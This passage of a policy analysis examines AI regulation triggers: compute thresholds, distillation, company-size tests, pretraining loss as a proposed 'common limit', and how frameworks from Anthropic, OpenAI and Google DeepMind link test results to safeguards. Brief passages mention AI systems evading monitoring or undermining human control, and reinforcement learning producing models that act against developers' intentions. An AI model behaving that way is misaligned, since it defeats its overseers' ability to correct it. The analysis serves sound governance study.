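In the EU, text written by the teacher is synthetic data, so the second row probably applies and the student is just over the threshold. When the teacher only rates existing text, the answer depends on whether rating is also an activity intended to improve the student. It plainly is, in the ordinary sense of those words, which would put the student in the third row. Epoch reads current policies as typically ignoring the teacher's own training, and a developer that built the teacher as a separate product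 can say that it was not training the student at the time.

California's count for the student is 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of its threshold. A company that made both models is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, so it keeps its general duties, but it does not have to publish a report on the student as a frontier model. If a different company trained the student on answers it collected through paid access to the teacher, the law does not cover that company.

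New York's original bill addressed this situation with a clause that counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training the student would cost about $6.3 million, so the clause would cover it. But Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same training would cost a little over $3 million by late 2026 and fall below the threshold. The amended Act appears to have dropped the clause when it adopted California's definitions. Order 14110 had no such clause and would not have covered the student.

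The law should not always add the teacher model's training compute to the smaller model's total. Thousands of small models learn from text that a large model wrote, and some of that text is freely available online. A count that traced every piece of text back to its source would classify a student's weekend project as a frontier model. A teacher can also pass on only one narrow skill. New York's minimum cost was a sensible way to exclude these cases, but it needed a figure that would stay effective as computing became cheaper.

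### How many models will cross the line?

Distillation and reasoning training may cause thresholds to cover too few models, but until recently many people worried more that thresholds would cover too many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how much computation the industry will use for training and how it will divide that between large and small models. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges).

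The number of new models crossing each fixed threshold also increases every year in the forecast. The number would stay nearly constant if a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's middle estimate is that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify throughout the period. Epoch AI also concludes, from its own projection, that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. It adds that its figures are probably too low for thresholds well behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to publish details of smaller models.

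These are counts of models, and a regulator's workload may grow more slowly because one company can release several qualifying models and reuse much of the paperwork. Some models will also stay inside the company that made them or never go on sale in Europe. Still, 300 models would be a lot for the European Commission to examine properly, and most of them would by then be far behind the leading models.

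A federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 would set a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The core of the American argument against this threshold is that it would cover more companies over time. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

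Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing prices fall. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $16 million by the end of 2028, and a run of 10^25 will cost less than $2 million. Whether this is a fault depends on what those models can do. If a $2 million model in 2028 can do what only the most advanced models could do in 2025, there may be good reason to monitor it. The figure of 10^27 for the leading models was less reliable, and it no longer held by the end of that week.

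### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about pretraining loss as a possible basis for limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

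Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not frontier models under California's definition, and Anthropic has no statutory duty to publish a report when it releases one of them. This may have changed little, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its main models anyway. But another developer could use the same compute to build an equally capable model and publish nothing. If none of its models had crossed the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer.

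In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. But they seem not to have expected frontier models to fall below the law's compute threshold within about a year of its passage.

Estimates of algorithmic progress make this speed less surprising. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capabilities a year later. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need only about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026. Such estimates are very uncertain, and progress does not come at a steady rate or reach every company at once. But even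 if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would be under 3 × 10^25 by December 2026.

Kaplan also reports that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which weakens the claim that outsiders can check the trigger. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI training on LessWrong, earlier guessed that some of the Claude Opus models had used 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks they probably used fewer than 10^26. Although Nesov is a careful estimator, his guess was apparently at least three times too high, and the threshold lay between it and the likely figure. Heim and Koessler's case for verification relies on data centres sharing their records with a regulator, which would avoid this problem. None of the laws here depends on such a system, so in practice developers count their own compute.

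The disclosure also undermines a reason Heim and Koessler gave for not worrying about the details of the count. They pointed out that compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% measurement error equals only two or three months of growth, and any serious developer will soon be well over the threshold whichever way it counts. But if developers can advance the frontier with about the same amount of compute, some may stay close to a threshold for years, and it will matter a great deal whether the rules count the compute used for synthetic data or a reward model.

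### How defenders of compute reply

Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov makes this point about Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods have since cut the requirement by a factor of about three. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take about 10^26 operations, and building a better model would take more. If so, the California threshold catches the very best models and misses those just behind them. This fits what Kaplan wrote, but it rests on one person's estimates, made after a disclosure showed the earlier ones to be too high.

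Epoch makes the argument more generally, expecting the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. A threshold can therefore still show where to look, even if it is a poor guide to exactly what a model can do. Kaplan, too, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute still matters as algorithms improve, because a company with better algorithms can generally do even better by using more compute.

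This supports using compute to rank models at a given time. It gives much weaker support to a fixed threshold such as 10^26, which a legislature chose when algorithms were less efficient. Heim and Koessler foresaw that better algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold. They also listed reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models above it are fairly safe, or too many small companies crossing it. There are now reasons to move it in both directions, because more efficient training lets capable models stay below it while cheaper computing pushes less capable ones above it.

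Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would probably bring most of the missing Claude models back in, although backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less" than 10^26, so some could fall below the lower threshold too. The change would also cover roughly twice as many models overall, closer to Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 than to their forecast for 10^26. Both forecasts may be too high if they rest on the sort of public estimates that Kaplan disputes. If the only immediate duty is to notify the regulator and run some tests, covering a hundred extra models may be worthwhile to avoid missing a few at the frontier.

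Some in California would prefer to rely less on a compute threshold. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November 2026 call for independent testing throughout training and release, and for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, using little compute would no longer exempt a company from all requirements, but someone would still have to decide which models to test first.

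## Could company size or pretraining loss replace compute?

A compute threshold applies to each model separately, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's threshold. Lawmakers could instead use the size of the company that builds a model, or how well the model predicts text after pretraining. Regulators can learn both before release without counting the operations used in training.

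### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call the first option entity-based regulation. The law would apply to a company based on the kind of business it is, as banking law applies to banks. With a trigger such as their $1 billion threshold for research spending, duties could cover the whole company, including how it protects its algorithms and how its staff use unreleased models.

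A spending threshold avoids most of the accounting problems of compute thresholds. A regulator does not have to decide whether a teacher model's compute belongs to its student, or how much weight to give reasoning training, because the money for all of it comes from the same budget. Training more efficiently does not exempt a company either. Anthropic spends far more than $1 billion a year, so the law would cover it however little compute each Claude model took.

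California's SB 53 already uses company size, but only in addition to a compute threshold. It reserves its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that doesn't meet the compute threshold falls outside the law, whatever its revenue.

Four imaginary companies show how much the choice of test matters:

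| Company | Compute over 10^26 | Revenue over $500m | Both, as in California | AI research over $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer with efficient training (largest model 8 × 10^25, revenue $10bn, research $5bn) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up living on investors' money (2 × 10^26, no revenue, research $2bn) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain (no large models, revenue $50bn, AI research $50m) | No | Yes | No | No |
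| Small, skilled laboratory (5 × 10^25, revenue $20m, research $200m) | No | No | No | No |

Revenue alone is a poor test. It covers the supermarket and misses the start-up, which in California would have to report on its model but would not need a safety framework. It also relies on past figures, so a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be covered until January 2028. Research spending classifies the first three companies correctly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids most of the delay by including what a company plans to spend in the current year.

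The California Report advised against generic company thresholds because they can miss small laboratories that train large models. At 2024 prices, a developer could spend $70 million on a final training run of 10^26 operations and another ten times that amount on salaries and experiments, and its total spending would still be well below $1 billion.

A spending test would probably catch a new danger when it first appears, because the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first. It helps less with dangers that spread. If a model could help an amateur make a weapon, the tenth company to build such a model matters as much as the first, and it may well be small.

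Spending is also harder to measure than it sounds. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and uses half of them to serve customers. Its research spending on chips this year could be $3 billion, $600 million if it spreads the cost over five years, or $300 million if it also leaves out the chips that serve customers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a carmaker's work on self-driving counts as advanced AI research. Outsiders can check revenue fairly easily, since large companies have audited accounts, but those accounts rarely separate AI research from other spending.

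Companies might try to game a size threshold, as some firms in other fields do by staying just below size limits. A company that really cuts its research to stay under the threshold has probably become a little less dangerous, but it could more easily move the research into a separate firm, which is why SB 53 counts affiliates. A company test also leaves someone to choose which models to examine, since a large developer may release dozens, most of them minor.

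### What pretraining loss measures

Loss might help with that choice, because it is a property of the model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text the model has not seen, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

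On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its internal software. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main values and the abilities OpenAI associates with them. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What came with it, according to OpenAI |
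|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Loss is attractive as a replacement for compute because it reflects how well the developer used its compute as well as how much it used. A commenter who posts as Tenobrus and works at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The comment said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute, which a compute count does not capture. Better training data also improves efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026)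 trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

### Common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to support his proposal that AI developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour). Pachocki expects models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to have further transformative abilities, but does not know which ones and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

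This duty would be much heavier than any that the compute thresholds now trigger. California requires developers that cross 10^26 operations to publish documents, whereas a common limit would make them stop once they reached it. A rough measure is easier to defend when it only triggers a duty to publish.

How soon a limit on pretraining loss would take effect depends on how one reads OpenAI's loss curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the curve. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate and in almost three years at the older one.

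The newer rate is based on less than a year of models, and METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration may also be a single jump. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's curve fits this account, since GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. Anthropic's curve, published in December, also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

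Broad indexes of capability show no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise test scores with little change in loss. If they are right, a regulator watching loss alone would have underestimated progress before 2026 and perhaps overestimated it since.

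### Whose tokens?

Loss per token can't be used to set a common limit because each developer has its own way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, while another splits it into "choco" and "late" and gives each part 50%. Both give the whole word a 25% chance, so they predict it equally well, but the first model's loss per token is 1.39 and the second's is 0.69.

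The same thing happens over a longer passage:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Tokens | 300 | 400 |
| Total loss | 240 | 240 |
| Loss per character | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would force Model B's developer to stop and let Model A's developer continue, although neither model is better. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* on the day Pachocki's article appeared. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy, because dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes the problem. Davidmanheim answered that competitors should not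 have to argue for a fair rule after someone else has drafted an unfair one.

Differences in training data are harder to remove. Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's test text is code, and recent models train more on code, so part of the fall in loss could reflect that change in training data. The best evidence that this is a small problem comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov measured the loss of 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection. After adjusting for tokens, the three sets of results agreed closely. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could quite easily assemble a shared test set for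 all the leading companies.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's curve in return, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

The most serious problem is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let o3, the stronger model, through. Pachocki lists this problem among the weaknesses of his measure.

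Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining loss. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, and the remaining pace could plausibly be 35% to 75% of the uncapped pace. The cap could slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't limit.

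Kaplan also thinks a developer could very easily raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that occur in the test. A developer could also make a subtler change. If a model with a loss of 0.68 is made to give a one-in-a-million probability to 1% of the tokens in the test, its loss rises to about 0.81. A model in the range that worries Pachocki would then look weaker than the ones OpenAI already sells.

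Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and always assigns its choice a 70% probability has a loss of 0.53. A model that is right 90% of the time but always assigns its choice a 99.9% probability has a higher loss, 0.69, despite being more accurate.

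The remaining objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining alone by investing more in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to allow more time for safety work could therefore shift development to the stage of training that most needs that work. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues add that those unused methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit is relaxed.

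### Checking the number

Pretraining loss is available earlier than most test results. A developer can track it during training, stop before reaching a limit, and use it to forecast how capable the finished model will be. But nobody can know the loss before the run begins, so it can't trigger security measures that need to be in place when training starts.

Anyone with the pretrained model and a suitable text can measure pretraining loss cheaply. Ivanov did so for all the downloadable models except one that did not fit on the machine. But the leading companies keep their pretrained models private, and OpenAI's test text is its own confidential code, so for now outsiders have to accept the published figures. An independent tester with access to the models would solve that. To catch deliberate manipulation, Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the training code and data, and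 give the model some extra training to see whether hidden abilities return. They still favour a loss limit because they expect auditors to notice the most blatant tricks and the rules to improve over time.

Choosing a limit for loss is mostly guesswork, because nobody knows how low loss can go, and near the floor a tiny improvement might bring a large gain in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to treat a loss of 0.70 as a boundary between safe and dangerous models. It matters less if the number is used only to choose which of a large company's models to examine first, and loss suits that purpose better than compute does.

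Kaplan would keep pretraining loss but also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first two require tests of the model, and the third also depends on how the company's researchers use it.

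## How do test results trigger safeguards at AI companies?

The leading AI companies already test their models to decide which safeguards to apply. Each company sets capability thresholds in advance, which are dangerous levels of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. It also describes what it will do once a model reaches them. The companies wrote these rules for themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026.

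### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover similar dangers but differ in when tests are due and who acts on the results. OpenAI's current version is the oldest of the three, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
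|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; automated AI research; evading human control |
| When an assessment is due | On releasing a significantly more capable model; for all current models, every three to six months | Before releasing a new frontier model | Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company; again after substantial changes |
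| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | The "appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

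At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and security measures against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board hears about the decision afterwards. The board has to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already causing the risk.

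Under its original, stricter policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses its research threshold in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

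OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The framework sets no standard for how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework is therefore a weak commitment.

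Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical levels as an early warning. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. They may add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. If they decide the model is still far from the critical level, they may instead move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also means that the staff can change the threshold that is meant to warn them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes a new tier of thresholds for less severe harms but calls the section on governance thin.

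All three companies allow themselves to use weaker safeguards if their competitors do. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, and OpenAI can relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The same test result can therefore lead to different safeguards depending on what other companies have released.

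### Shown to be dangerous, or not ruled out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could add safeguards only if tests show that the model is dangerous, or add them unless tests rule the danger out.

Suppose a company would worry about a model that succeeds at a dangerous task at least 10% of the time. It gives the model ten attempts, and all ten fail. This is weak evidence that the model's success rate is below 10%, because a model with a true rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The table below uses a common statistical standard, which counts a result as evidence against a claim if a true claim would produce that result no more than 5% of the time.

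| Attempts | Successes that rule the danger out | Successes that leave it open | Successes that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 0 to 3 | 4 or more |
| 29 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |

The choice of rule matters only when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. If a test gives the model ten attempts, a company that waits for proof of danger would do nothing after three successes, while a company that has to rule the danger out would add safeguards even if all ten attempts failed.

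Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for danger. The stricter rule weakens that incentive because the duty applies until the developer rules the danger out, which requires careful testing. However, some harmless models get safeguards they don't need, and once models are too capable for any test to rule out danger, the requirement becomes permanent.

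Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed it to release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold or had ASL-3 protections. In one trial, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic considered an increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an increase of five times a significant added risk. The result was acceptable but close enough to the limit that Anthropic could not rule out the danger, and it added the protections without having concluded that the model needed them.

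OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Critical, its highest risk level. A model reaches this level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After several days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out, and it announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Waiting for proof would have been a poor plan, since a full demonstration would involve something close to breaking into many critical systems.

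Google DeepMind uses the same rule to define its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the threshold when the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has been less strict about its higher threshold for biology. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would predict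 a sudden jump in ability.

These are best guesses that a model is below the threshold. If Anthropic had used the rule it applied to Opus 4, its own doubts might have triggered the next set of safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed the definition of the threshold. In 2025 it covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under the latest revision, which took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the launch of Mythos 5, a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat that worries it, and that may well be true. But a model that helps experts a lot without replacing them could have met the 2025 definition and might not meet the current one.

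The November judgment made little practical difference because Anthropic already had strong biology safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards for biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research or security work have to apply. If Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic planned to extend its safeguards to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the industry would have changed more, probably calling for much stronger security against theft of the model, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

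MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the September judgment, finds that Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. It urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests that involve people, and commission independent assessments of the risk.

Safeguards can also fail after a threshold has triggered them. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). More accurate tests of the model's abilities would not have prevented the gap.

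### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research currently focuses on AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Acceleration counts as dramatic if one year brings as much progress as would otherwise take two. In the policy's example, effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

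In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, the unredacted report gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective compute by 76, while a doubling would multiply it by 81, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

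METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private material, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by November. If Anthropic had been required to act unless it could rule out the acceleration, it would have had to treat the threshold as met in August.

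Anthropic made its next disclosures in documents for investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the three versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

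In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about one model. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects.

Acting on expectations has a clear advantage for this danger, because by the time faster progress shows up in the scores of finished models, the research that produced it is over and the next round may already be moving faster. Waiting for those scores would turn the threshold into an outcome trigger that lags by months.

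The drawback of relying on a forecast is that outsiders can't rerun it as they can a test. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic required it to leave them out of its published report. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic's judgment. A company usually has little reason to declare early that it has met a threshold, since this brings extra duties, although investors also like to hear about rapid progress.

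Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical work on AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or the models, pursue ambitious security research, and test its safeguards more aggressively. On 10 November it was still evaluating what the determination implied.

### The score depends on the budget

Most tests of AI agents limit how much text a model can read and write before it has to stop. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied that limit and found that it greatly affects the result.

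About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it could use at least 30 million tokens. Harder tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the attempts that matter most for judging whether a model has reached a danger threshold.

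AISI also measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon for frontier models from about 2 hours to 14. If a company set its threshold at one working day, the same model would be far below it with the smaller limit and well above it with the larger one. The larger limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 4.7 months to roughly three.

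A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the tester also shows that more tokens would not have raised the score. AISI's remedy is to test at several token limits and see whether the score levels off. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit, so the limit did not lower the results. Extra tokens raise scores more in areas such as coding and hacking, where a model can check its own work and try again.

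AI companies can afford thorough testing. At the list price of Mythos 5.2, 50 million tokens cost between $400 and $2,000, depending on how many of them the model writes. With that many tokens per attempt, one attempt at each of 78 tasks would cost at most $156,000. That is a small sum for a frontier developer but could be a large one for a university or small charity that wants to check the developer's results.

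### Tests that models outgrow

Larger budgets do not help once a model can do nearly everything in the test. According to ai.rud.is, models had reached this point on Anthropic's best tests of AI research tasks by August, which is one reason the company relies on measures of its overall progress instead.

METR described the same problem in a November 2026 analysis of the model abilities that matter for AI research. Its version of the time horizon, which uses a 50% success rate, was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. To find out how much further the models can go, testers need tasks that would take an expert several days, and experts willing to do them.

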